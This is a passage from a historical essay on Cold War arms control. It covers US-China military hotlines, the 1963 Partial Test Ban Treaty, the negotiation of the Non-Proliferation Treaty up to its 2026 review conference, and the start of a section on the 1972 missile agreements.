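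These channels have tended to fail when Washington most wanted to use them. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Jiang Zemin at first would not take President Clinton's call. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, and American officials struggled for hours to get anyone in Beijing to answer. China called off the maritime talks in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023 the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

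This may be partly because Chinese officers are wary of saying anything before the party leadership has decided on a position. But Beijing also objects on principle. It holds that foreign militaries have no right to conduct surveillance in the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast where it controls fishing and other resources, and the United States disagrees. A rule on how to pass a surveillance ship safely would suggest that the ship has a right to be there. American officials recall Chinese counterparts comparing such rules to a seat belt for a driver who speeds. From Beijing's point of view, some risk of collision is useful because it may keep the Americans away.

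By 1970 the United States and the Soviet Union were following each other's ships across several oceans, so either could be harassed. Off China's coast, by contrast, most of the close surveillance was American. China's position has softened a little as its navy has begun to sail further. In 2014 the United States and China agreed on non-binding rules for encounters at sea, and they added rules for aircraft a year later.

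### Why agreement was possible, and whether it was cheap

The hotline took six months from the American offer to signature, and the Chernobyl conventions took five months from the accident. The sea agreement took eighteen months once Moscow was willing to talk, but more than four years from the first American proposal. The earlier Baruch Plan talks lasted over three years without result.

Both sides gained from these agreements, regardless of which was stronger, because an unintended war would hurt both. They also gave up little that they needed for fighting. And they could avoid the monitoring trade-off almost entirely, because neither side had to enter the other's bases to check compliance. A captain could see when a destroyer cut across his bow, and operators could test a telegraph line by sending a message.

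An obvious objection is that these agreements were easy to reach because they restrained so little. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026) makes a similar point about a planned US-Chinese channel for AI incidents, treating it as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control because it would neither restrain the two countries nor come with verification. By that standard, the hotline isn't arms control either, although Miller calls it the first arms control agreement between the superpowers. The accidents agreement mostly fails the standard too, because it leaves each government to judge its own safeguards.

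The objection is weaker against the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It left both fleets as large as before, but it limited military conduct by prohibiting forms of harassment that both navies had been using. The Soviet Union turned down talks for more than two years while its captains were still using those methods, so it presumably valued them.

States sometimes resist agreements that would require them to give up little. Rules at sea would not have required China to give up any ships or missiles, but it still resisted them for years because it thought they would help the Americans stay in nearby waters. Fear of accidents led to agreement much more readily when both sides wanted to continue the dangerous activity and make it safer than when one side wanted it to stop.

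## The 1963 test ban: radioactive fallout, the arms race and the Chinese bomb

On 5 August 1963, less than seven weeks after the hotline agreement, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial (or Limited) Test Ban Treaty, agreeing to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The hotline had required the armed forces to give up almost nothing, but many generals and weapons designers thought they could not do without tests. The hotline was meant to prevent an accidental war that might never happen, while the tests were already spreading radioactive dust around the world.

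### Fallout

On 28 February 1954 (1 March local time), the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in the Castle Bravo test. The testers expected a yield of about 8 megatons but got 15, roughly a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. A military study that May, since declassified and included in Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), found that such an explosion contaminated about 5,000 square miles heavily enough to endanger life. Radioactive ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and its 23 crew became ill. One died that September, and radiation played at least some part in his death.

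People far from any test site worried about strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions that the body treats much like calcium. It fell on pasture, passed through cows into milk, and settled in children's bones and teeth. From 1958, scientists and volunteers in St Louis collected baby teeth to measure it, eventually about 320,000. Their first results, published in *Science* in November 1961, showed that children born later in the 1950s had absorbed more than those born earlier. The survey's best-known finding came too late to influence the treaty. It showed that children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950, but the children born in 1963 did not lose their baby teeth until around 1970.

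The teeth showed how much strontium children had absorbed but not how much harm it did. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, denied that they damaged anyone's health, though its internal studies raised questions about strontium-90 in food. The effects of very small doses are still disputed. In 2001 a study by two US health agencies tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

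Protest grew along with the testing. The three nuclear powers carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, called for a test ban. In 1957 American campaigners founded the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, and early in 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists.

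In private records, American officials talk about world opinion much more than about illness. President Eisenhower told his National Security Council in May 1954 that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," and argued that a pause in testing would put the Russians on the spot. Four years later his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". Both men treated fallout mainly as a political problem created by other people's fear, though neither remark proves that the speaker was indifferent to fallout itself.

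### The quarrel over inspections

The first negotiations aimed to ban every kind of test. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, which put the United States under pressure to follow. That summer Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to study whether compliance with a ban could be verified. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other two nuclear powers, the Soviet Union and Britain, did the same. All three hurried through some last tests, and talks on a permanent ban opened on 31 October. The testing moratorium that followed lasted almost three years.

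Underground tests were the hardest to monitor, because they shake the ground as a small earthquake does and scientists could not always distinguish the two on a seismograph. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Within months the problem seemed to get worse. The US Air Force wrongly concluded from new test data that the Geneva scientists had been too optimistic, because it had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists rightly challenged the numbers, but the Air Force kept its work so secret that the Americans took years to find the mistake.

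Albert Latter, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a government could also cheat by setting off a test in a huge cavern to muffle the explosion. In theory, a 100-kiloton test could then look like one of half a kiloton. A test of only 10 kilotons would have needed a cavern of about a million cubic metres, and John McCloy, a former adviser to Dulles, thought the difficulties of digging it "almost insurmountable". Still, in July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser told him that inspectors would have to visit about 1,715 tremors a year to have any real chance of catching a series of small tests.

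Nobody proposed that many inspections. In the summer of 1960 the Americans and British wanted 20 a year in the Soviet Union, and the Soviets offered three. In 1961 the Americans said they could accept as few as 12, but by the end of that year the Soviets had withdrawn their offer. Khrushchev again offered two or three in December 1962. He said an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat that Washington would settle for two to four, but Dean denied it. By then the official American position was eight to ten, and Kennedy had privately authorised his negotiators to accept five.

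Burr and Montford doubt that closing the gap of two inspections a year would have produced a complete test ban, because the two sides had not agreed on how an inspection would work either. Kennedy would also have needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, where conservatives in both parties already thought his terms too weak. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, could probably have blocked a treaty by testifying against it.

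Khrushchev's objection to inspections was another instance of the monitoring trade-off. He told the British ambassador in March 1963 that the West wanted inspections to bring in spies, and he later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Inspections did have intelligence value, and Eisenhower had privately counted getting "qualified observers" inside the Soviet Union as an advantage of a test ban.

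### A ban without inspectors

A ban that left out underground tests avoided this problem, because each side could detect most other tests from outside its rival's territory. Arms controllers call the satellites, radars and listening posts used for this "national technical means". When the Soviet Union broke the moratorium on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, American acoustic sensors picked up the first explosion almost immediately.

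The West had been offering some version of this limited ban since April 1959. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed an atmospheric ban without inspections two days after the Soviet test, and Khrushchev turned it down. In October 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever, over the Arctic. In August 1962 Khrushchev rejected another limited treaty, which would have banned tests in the atmosphere, space and the sea.

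Then, on 2 July 1963, Khrushchev proposed such a treaty himself in a speech in East Berlin. On 15 July he met the American and British negotiators, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, in Moscow and withdrew his offer of two or three inspections. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting records that Harriman saw "obviously no use arguing". The negotiators initialled a treaty ten days after the meeting, and the Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

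The West had offered much the same treaty for years, so the question is why Khrushchev changed his mind. Fallout is a weak explanation, because it had been a public issue since 1954. The Cuban missile crisis had made both governments keener on an agreement, and in June Kennedy had given a speech about peace that Khrushchev called the best by any president since Roosevelt. The Soviet Union had also begun quarrelling openly with China, which was trying to build a bomb.

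### Kennedy and the Chinese bomb

Kennedy told Americans on television on 26 July 1963 that the treaty could reduce tension, free the world from the fear and danger of fallout, help prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, and limit the arms race in a way that left the United States more secure. He spoke about children with cancer in their bones and leukaemia in their blood, and said that even one such child should concern everyone.

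Kennedy worried about the spread of nuclear weapons. He had said in March that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. His speeches left out how far his government had considered going to stop China. In January 1963 Harriman wrote to him that cooperation with Moscow might "compel China to stop nuclear development". In April the Joint Chiefs finished a study of ways to make China accept a test ban, ranging from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on its weapons plants. Both documents appear in Burr and Richelson's *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001).

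At a White House meeting on 21 June, William Foster, the head of Kennedy's arms control agency, said that Washington and Moscow together could deal with China's programme, "even if it required an accidental drop" on the Chinese plants. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) shows that government censors cut the reference to an accidental drop when they first published the record. The remark appears in one official's diary, and nobody seems to have explained how such a drop would be carried out.

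Burr and Montford report that Kennedy instructed Harriman to sound out Khrushchev about joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme. Khrushchev didn't take up the idea, arguing that the Chinese would become "more restrained" once they had nuclear weapons. On 18 July Harriman told Washington in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that he had raised China whenever he could, "so far without anything to show for it".

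Kennedy signed anyway, so the treaty cannot have depended on a joint plan against China. He and his advisers still hoped that it would make a Chinese test more embarrassing, though some of them doubted that it would stop anyone. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* records that, at a meeting in late July, Kennedy decided not to withdraw if China merely refused to sign, but to reconsider if China seemed about to test. China tested fourteen months after the signing, and the United States stayed in. The Americans must therefore have thought the treaty worth having even if it failed to stop the Chinese bomb, the one that worried them most.

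### What Khrushchev wanted

Harriman thought Khrushchev had changed his mind because of his battle with the Chinese for leadership of the communist movement, which Harriman called Khrushchev's "first preoccupation". In his view, since China would not sign, Khrushchev would isolate it by getting as many other countries as possible to sign. Yuri Zhukov, the foreign editor of *Pravda*, had told Harriman that "all 130 countries" should join, and that pressure on China from the developing world, particularly Africa, would then be very great. Harriman admitted that his theory was still too vague to base tactics on.

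As early as 1958, State Department analysts guessed that a test ban would help Moscow resist Chinese requests for nuclear weapons. In 1959 the Soviet Union refused to give China a sample bomb and cited the test ban talks as a reason. During the Moscow negotiations, the wife of the Soviet foreign minister told the American ambassador that the treaty would be a way to call China to account when it tested. The State Department intelligence memo *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability* (Hughes, 1963) concluded that the Soviet leaders were clearly against a Chinese bomb, whatever Khrushchev had said to Harriman.

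Khrushchev had other reasons too. He feared that West Germany would get nuclear weapons, either its own or through a fleet that the United States proposed to share with its European allies. He also wanted to spend less on arms. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev opened the meeting of 15 July by talking about the burden of military spending. The CIA's assessment later that month listed as reasons the spread of nuclear weapons, China, and a calmer Europe that would allow defence cuts at home. This evidence is mostly American guesswork, and it doesn't show which reason mattered most to Khrushchev.

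### Why testing went underground

The signatories declared that they wanted "an end to the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances", as quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016). Most of the treaty's terms fit that aim. It bans tests in the air and the sea, which spread radioactive material widely. Underground tests usually don't, and the treaty allows them only if no radioactive debris leaves the testing state's territory, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

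A government that wanted to end the arms race, or to keep new countries from developing a bomb, had reason to ban underground tests as well. They remained legal partly because the American and Soviet governments, which had both said they wanted a complete ban, could not agree on inspections. The American military also insisted on continuing underground tests. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on four conditions: an "aggressive" programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better monitoring of other countries.

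Some American officials saw the treaty as a way to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had advised Kennedy in 1962 that even a complete ban would probably favour the United States, because it led in the design of small, powerful warheads. After the negotiators agreed on the text, he told the West German chancellor that the treaty would preserve an American lead in nuclear technology that the Soviets could never close. He was trying to win over an annoyed ally, but he had made much the same case to Kennedy in private.

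The United States and the Soviet Union carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962, many of them in the atmosphere. After 1963 they stopped atmospheric tests but went on testing underground at a high rate. By the time they ended all testing in the early 1990s, the United States had carried out 815 underground tests and the Soviet Union 496, compared with fewer than 220 atmospheric tests each.

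The National Security Archive (2013) found that radioactive gas and particles from American and Soviet underground tests sometimes leaked across borders after the treaty took effect, and that both governments escaped public criticism over these possible breaches. If fallout had been their overriding concern, they would probably have pressed each other harder about the leaks. But they did give up the tests that produced by far the most fallout.

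### France and China stay out

France had tested its first bomb in 1960 and needed more tests to build a reliable arsenal. Underground tests were possible but more expensive. Kennedy wrote to President de Gaulle suggesting that the United States might help in ways that would make French atmospheric tests unnecessary. De Gaulle refused because the help would come with limits on how France could use its weapons, and he thought such limits were incompatible with sovereignty. France carried out about 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific by the mid-1970s.

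China objected to the treaty. Two days after the signing, its ambassador in Warsaw told his American counterpart that the treaty would let the nuclear powers "consolidate their nuclear monopoly", since it allowed the United States to keep making weapons and testing them underground. The argument served China's interests, as it was preparing to test its own bomb, but it was also a fair description of the treaty's effect. China carried out 23 atmospheric tests, the last in 1980.

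The two refusals show that the treaty could do little to keep nuclear weapons from states determined to have them. They also left Washington still worried about China. The National Security Archive quotes Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, as saying late in 1963 that American interest in a formal agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons was "95% percent because of Communist China".

### Public pressure or great-power interest?

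Historians disagree about how much the protesters mattered. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the disarmament movement, argues that public pressure pushed reluctant governments into the moratorium and then the treaty. One of his better examples is Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who co-founded the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy. Cousins met Khrushchev secretly to try to resolve the dispute over inspections, and Kennedy's June speech included some of Cousins's wording. Marc Trachtenberg, a historian of Cold War diplomacy, instead sees the treaty as part of a settlement over Europe in which West Germany would remain without nuclear weapons, while Burr and Richelson emphasise China.

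Wittner's account best explains the years before 1963. American officials repeatedly kept the talks going, or delayed tests, because they feared the reaction abroad. Kennedy resumed underground testing in September 1961 but waited seven months before testing in the atmosphere, and even then he worried that a test in Nevada would produce a mushroom cloud that people could photograph. But public pressure did not stop either superpower from resuming tests, and there is little sign that it was much stronger in July 1963 than it had been the year before, when Khrushchev rejected nearly the same treaty.

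Great-power interest explains the timing better than the protests do, but the plan that Harriman attributed to Khrushchev, to use the treaty to isolate China, would not have worked without the protesters. Refusing to sign would isolate China only if people in other countries cared about the treaty. Harriman described testing as a "highly emotional subject" in the developing countries whose support Moscow and Beijing were competing for, and fallout was largely the reason it had become one.

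## The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968: rivals united by fear of further nuclear states

The test ban left any country free to build a bomb and test it underground. Five years later, on 1 July 1968, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and more than 50 other states signed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) to stop more countries from building nuclear weapons. It now has 191 members.

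### Who promised what

The treaty sorts its members by date. A state that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Everyone else joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The main articles, as they stand in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (UNODA is the UN's disarmament office), work like this:

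- Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states may not hand over nuclear weapons, or control of them, "to any recipient whatsoever", or help a non-nuclear state to build them.
- Under Article II, the non-nuclear states may not build, acquire or accept such weapons.
- Under Article III, the non-nuclear states must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all the nuclear material in their civilian programmes, so that none goes into bombs. The nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. Exporters may sell nuclear material to non-nuclear states only if the IAEA can check it.
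- Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy and promises wide sharing of the technology. Article V promises cheap access to the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, a technique that engineers then hoped to use for large excavations.
- Under Article VI, every member must negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline.
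- Under Article X, a member may leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The same article called for a conference after 25 years to decide the treaty's future, and in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely.

So the treaty did not require any state to give up nuclear weapons it already had. Its preamble begins with the devastation that nuclear war would bring on "all mankind", but its firm prohibitions deal only with the spread of nuclear weapons.

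The two superpowers had failed to agree on inspections in 1946 and again in the test ban talks. In the NPT they accepted much more thorough inspections than Khrushchev had ever offered, which they could do because the inspectors would visit other countries.

### The Irish resolution and the NATO fleet

Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, brought a resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons to the United Nations every year from 1958 to 1961. The State Department at first considered it "potentially dangerous", according to the National Security Archive's *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war*. The State Department's official history, *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018), explains that Washington feared a treaty would interfere with NATO's nuclear arrangements and that the Soviet Union might evade it. The United States reluctantly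 supported the 1959 version and voted against the next one. In December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously approved a modified text, the first time the superpowers had voted the same way on an arms control issue at the UN.

They could do this partly because they disagreed about what the resolution meant. It called on nuclear states not to give up "control" of their weapons. The Americans thought this allowed them to keep weapons on allied soil and to create the Multilateral Force, a planned fleet of missile ships that NATO members would own and crew together. The Soviets insisted that a treaty must rule out the fleet, because West Germany would be part of it.

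The American and Soviet governments both feared a West German bomb. According to the Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*, Kennedy told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that one purpose of the fleet was to make it "less possible for the Germans to press for nuclear weapons". The Soviet diplomat Georgi Kornienko thought that handling the weapons would instead give the West Germans "the nuclear disease". In September 1962 Kennedy privately told the British defence minister that the United States might have to "haul out" its troops if West Germany started a weapons programme.

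American intelligence had no evidence that West Germany planned to build a bomb. In 1954 the West German chancellor had renounced making one, but nobody could be sure that later governments would feel bound by his promise. Analysts also thought that the country's large civilian nuclear programme could eventually bring it close to a weapon.

### China's test and the Gilpatric report

China exploded its first nuclear device in October 1964. Kennedy's approach to Khrushchev the year before had failed, and a month before the test President Johnson's advisers provisionally ruled out a pre-emptive strike, according to records at the National Security Archive. By then American officials were worrying about which countries would follow. In the late 1964 paper *Program to Limit the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Foster counted at least three or four more states that already had the means to build a bomb.

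Johnson asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, to study the problem. Its findings of January 1965 are printed in the State Department's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation*. State Department records show that the White House did not want the findings discussed in public, which makes them unusually good evidence of American motives. The committee warned that the world was approaching "a point of no return". It thought that if India or Japan built a bomb, Pakistan, Israel and Egypt would probably follow, and that it would then be unrealistic to expect West Germany to hold back.

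The committee feared that more nuclear states would make the balance with the Soviet Union less stable and put millions of American lives at risk. It also predicted that "our diplomatic and military influence would wane", and it considered new arsenals a threat even if they belonged to friendly countries. It recommended strong pressure on seven countries, including West Germany, France and Japan, to join a treaty.

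The members could not agree about the fleet. Several thought that without something like it, the West Germans would eventually want their own bomb, while others thought that consulting them more about NATO's nuclear plans would be enough. They did agree that work on a treaty should not wait for an answer.

### The concession that made a joint draft possible

The United States could not make progress on a treaty until it decided to drop the fleet, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). By August 1965 the plan was fading, and the superpowers began submitting draft treaties to the disarmament committee in Geneva. The Soviets still wanted wording that would prevent a similar scheme later. Records in the Wilson Center Digital Archive show that this was the main dispute in talks in autumn 1966, when Gromyko wanted an explicit ban on transferring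 weapons through a military alliance.

Disagreements over the transfer and control of nuclear weapons held up the talks for almost three years. The Americans eventually accepted a ban on transfers "to any recipient whatsoever". PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025), a Russian study, points out that this ban covers alliances.

Gromyko made concessions too. American notes from 17 October 1966, held by the National Security Archive, record that he dropped his objection to nuclear consultation inside NATO and accepted that the treaty would not restrain countries already at war. The United States could therefore keep warheads under American guard in West Germany for West German forces to use if war broke out. American officials assured the West Germans that the treaty permitted whatever it did not prohibit, but avoided flaunting this to the Soviets.

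Most European governments disliked the idea of the fleet, which made it easier for the United States to give up. The main drawback was West German resentment, and State Department officials had resisted a treaty because they feared it.

On 24 August 1967 the superpowers presented identical drafts with the inspection article left blank. Members of Euratom, the Western European nuclear energy community, thought their own inspections were good enough. The Soviet Union distrusted those inspections because every Euratom member belonged to NATO, and it took many more months to agree on how the IAEA would check them. The August drafts also had no separate article on disarmament. The superpowers added one later, after Mexico and other non-aligned countries pressed for changes, which suggests that they included disarmament to win support for the treaty rather than because they wanted it.

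### Were the superpowers colluding?

Scholars have tended to describe the NPT as either a grand bargain or a cartel. In the first view, most countries gave up the bomb in exchange for civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. In the second, the countries that had the bomb forced everyone else to go without.

Coe and Vaynman combine these views in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). On their account, most states would rather live in a world with few nuclear powers and will comply voluntarily. A few want the bomb regardless, and the superpowers have to coerce them, which is feasible only because there are so few. Each superpower also has to trust the other not to take advantage by helping a country under pressure. Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the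 expense of other states.

Their evidence includes the negotiations themselves and a dataset of how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke its rules. They find that the superpowers generally put pressure on such states instead of offering help. They also argue that the superpowers could have promoted a treaty in the 1950s, but still saw advantages in letting some of their clients have the bomb. Both superpowers changed their minds after France and China acquired nuclear weapons and became much more troublesome allies.

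The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes this last step in a set of reviews (Maddux and Macdonald 2017, *Article Review Forum 68*). He accepts that the superpowers colluded once they had agreed on Article I, but he thinks they came together because each could now destroy the other, which forced them to stabilise Europe. He also thinks the Soviets were worried about Germany all along. He cites a Soviet diplomat at the UN who said the treaty was "directed against the FRG" (West Germany) and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension. When India tested a device in 1974, the Soviet Union did not criticise it.

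American policy was inconsistent too. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States wanted Pakistan's help, and Defense Secretary Harold Brown said Washington would set aside its objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme "for the time being". Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, in *A subtle call to greatness*, argue that the Cold War gave countries outside the treaty chances to evade superpower pressure, and that efforts against proliferation strengthened after it ended. If they are right, having two superpowers made the treaty harder to enforce in some ways, even if cooperation between the superpowers made it possible.

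Nuti's explanation fits the Soviet evidence better. In September 1963 Gromyko told Western ministers that an agreement would be worth having without China, which would be surprising if Moscow wanted one because of its trouble with China. Coe and Vaynman's account fits the American evidence better, since the Gilpatric committee worried about losing influence over friendly states. Both governments described the danger as the spread of nuclear weapons, but American officials feared a long chain of new nuclear states, while Soviet officials were mainly worried about one particular country.

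### Why countries without the bomb signed

The superpowers could not have coerced more than a hundred countries. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, models the decision whether to build a bomb as a problem between pairs of rivals. Let *z* be the intensity of a rivalry and *c* the cost of building one bomb. If only one rival builds, it gains *z − c* and the other loses *z*. If both build, each loses *c*, and if neither does, both get zero. If *z* exceeds *c*, each is better off building whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither built than if both did.

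If a treaty's sponsors offer a reward *a* for joining and threaten a penalty *d* for staying out, a state will join when *a + d* is at least *z − c*. A small reward or penalty is therefore enough to persuade states with mild rivalries, and offering every state a reward large enough for the most threatened one would be wasteful. Verdier argues that the superpowers instead offered the same treaty to all, added private deals for states that needed more, and punished some that still refused.

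Civilian technology was probably enough to persuade countries such as Mexico, Senegal and Morocco to join. They were at peace with their neighbours, and joining gave them access to American fuel for research reactors. Countries with larger nuclear industries sometimes saw the treaty as a threat to their technology. NonPro Archive's *Intelligence Memorandum* (2023) summarises an American report that lists scientific progress among the concerns of West Germany, Italy, Japan and India.

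Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the Americans in 1963 that his country could build a bomb "rather quickly and quite easily". He said there was no desire to, but that the decision would depend on whether West Germany got nuclear weapons, and he hoped a great-power agreement would spare his government the decision. Sweden belonged to no alliance, so it needed West Germany's signature more than anything else from the treaty.

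West Germany had less to gain. *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (National Security Archive, 1967), an American briefing paper, traced its reluctance to a mostly unspoken concern about permanently giving up access to nuclear weapons while the Soviet Union still blocked German reunification. It also predicted "tremendous" international pressure to sign. West German leaders asked repeatedly whether they would still have access to American warheads in a war, and whether a future European union could inherit the British and French bombs. Johnson joked that the Germans had practically written the treaty, which they later signed in 1969.

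India refused to join. According to American records, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi saw no alternative to keeping the nuclear option open, "with China at her back, and Pakistan lurking on the sidelines". India also objected to dividing the world into two classes of states, but Italian officials complained about "second-class status" too, and Italy eventually joined. Italy and West Germany had an American guarantee, while the most the Gilpatric committee would consider for India was an assurance of help against nuclear attack, preferably without a formal commitment. The treaty also did much less for India than for Sweden, because it would keep the bomb from the neighbour Sweden feared but recognised China as a nuclear-weapon state.

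For Sweden and Pakistan, the main question was what their rivals did. Pakistan would not join because India had not, and Argentina and Chile stayed out because Brazil had not joined. Verdier's basic model does not account for this, because the reward and penalty needed to win a state over are the same whether or not its rival joins.

Alliance guarantees did not always persuade states to give up the nuclear option. Australia had such a guarantee, but its prime minister still opposed renouncing nuclear weapons for a period as long as 25 years. South Korea sought a French plant that could separate plutonium for bombs. It dropped the plan after the United States threatened to cut off supplies for a reactor under construction and promised to keep its troops in the country. A similar episode followed in Taiwan in 1975 and 1976.

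The effect of norms is harder to judge. The Norwegian analysts M. Maerli and S. Lodgaard say the treaty's norm helped keep the number of nuclear states down to nine. The political scientist Etel Solingen thinks leaders' concern for their own political survival may have mattered more. The norm also can't explain much about why the first members joined, because the treaty itself helped to create it, though it may help explain why later governments stayed.

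### How well the treaty has held

In the mid-1960s American intelligence warned that as many as 15 countries had reasons to build the bomb. The National Security Archive counts five that have acquired nuclear weapons since the treaty was signed: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. South Africa later gave its weapons up. Israel, India and Pakistan never signed the treaty, but several other long-standing objectors, including France, China, Argentina and Brazil, joined in the 1990s. This record is much better than officials expected, although American alliances probably account for part of it.

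In 1968 a State Department analyst pointed out that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" as a member of the treaty, then withdraw and quickly build a bomb. North Korea followed a similar path, except that it broke its inspection agreement long before it announced its withdrawal in 2003. It tested a bomb three years later. Verdier links the acceleration of its programme to the loss of Soviet protection around 1990, which fits the view that security guarantees had helped keep some countries from seeking nuclear weapons.

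Iran has stayed in the treaty, but the IAEA's board has found that it broke its inspection obligations. The United States and Israel, both nuclear-armed, have attacked Iranian nuclear sites that were under IAEA inspection. This dispute dominated the 2026 Review Conference, a meeting that members hold about every five years. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that American diplomats insisted on a sentence saying Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks. On 22 May the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, gave up on a joint document without putting it to the members.

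The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without agreement. The United States had blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and Russia had done so in 2022 over a Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. These failures do not change anyone's legal duties, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, stressed in the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The members plan to meet again in 2031.

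The split among the great powers is more worrying for the treaty than the failure to agree on a document. After the main text failed, Russia, China and Iran blocked even a decision on procedure, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). A paragraph on North Korea's weapons had already been removed from the draft, apparently because Russia objected. A January 2026 brief from the Quincy Institute describes Russia and China as undermining sanctions they once supported. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that such a split will cause trouble for the treaty, since a country under pressure can now hope for a great power's protection.

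Many non-nuclear states complain that the nuclear powers have not met their obligations under Article VI, and in 2017 some of them negotiated a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons. Flatoff and Kimball report that in 2026 the five recognised nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft.

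## Missile treaties from 1972 to 2026: fear of a rival's advantage

On the day the NPT opened for signature in July 1968, President Johnson announced that the United States and the Soviet Union would also discuss limits on their own missiles. Unlike the NPT, which obliged other countries to go without nuclear weapons, the missile talks would restrict the two negotiating governments themselves. In 1972 they signed their first agreements on long-range missiles and on defences against them.

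### Why defences could drive an offensive race

A nuclear power deters attack by being able to strike back. Suppose a country expects 300 of its single-warhead missiles to survive a surprise attack. If its rival has 300 interceptors that each stop one warhead, none will get through. The country can respond by putting three warheads on each missile. The surviving missiles would then carry 900 warheads, and 600 would get past the interceptors. But the rival now faces three times as many warheads and cannot be sure that they are only for striking back.

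In the 1960s, the Soviet Union began building a missile defence around Moscow. President Johnson had authorised work in January 1965 on missiles carrying several warheads that could be sent to separate targets, known as MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles). American officials justified MIRVs partly as a hedge against Soviet defences (Kieninger 2016, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*).

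In January 1967, Johnson described the problem in a secret letter to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, which Perkovich quotes in *No Losers*. Johnson wrote that he was under pressure to build defences and more weapons that could get past Soviet defences. If he did, the Soviets would feel forced to do the same, and both countries would face "colossal costs without substantially enhancing the security of our own peoples".

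Kosygin agreed in principle to talk, but when the two men met that June he changed the subject whenever Johnson raised it. He had reason to wait, because a freeze would have preserved the American lead. The United States had 1,054 long-range land-based missiles, and American officials expected the Soviet Union to have at most about 550 by the middle of 1968. By 1972 the Soviets had about 1,600.

### The agreements of 1972

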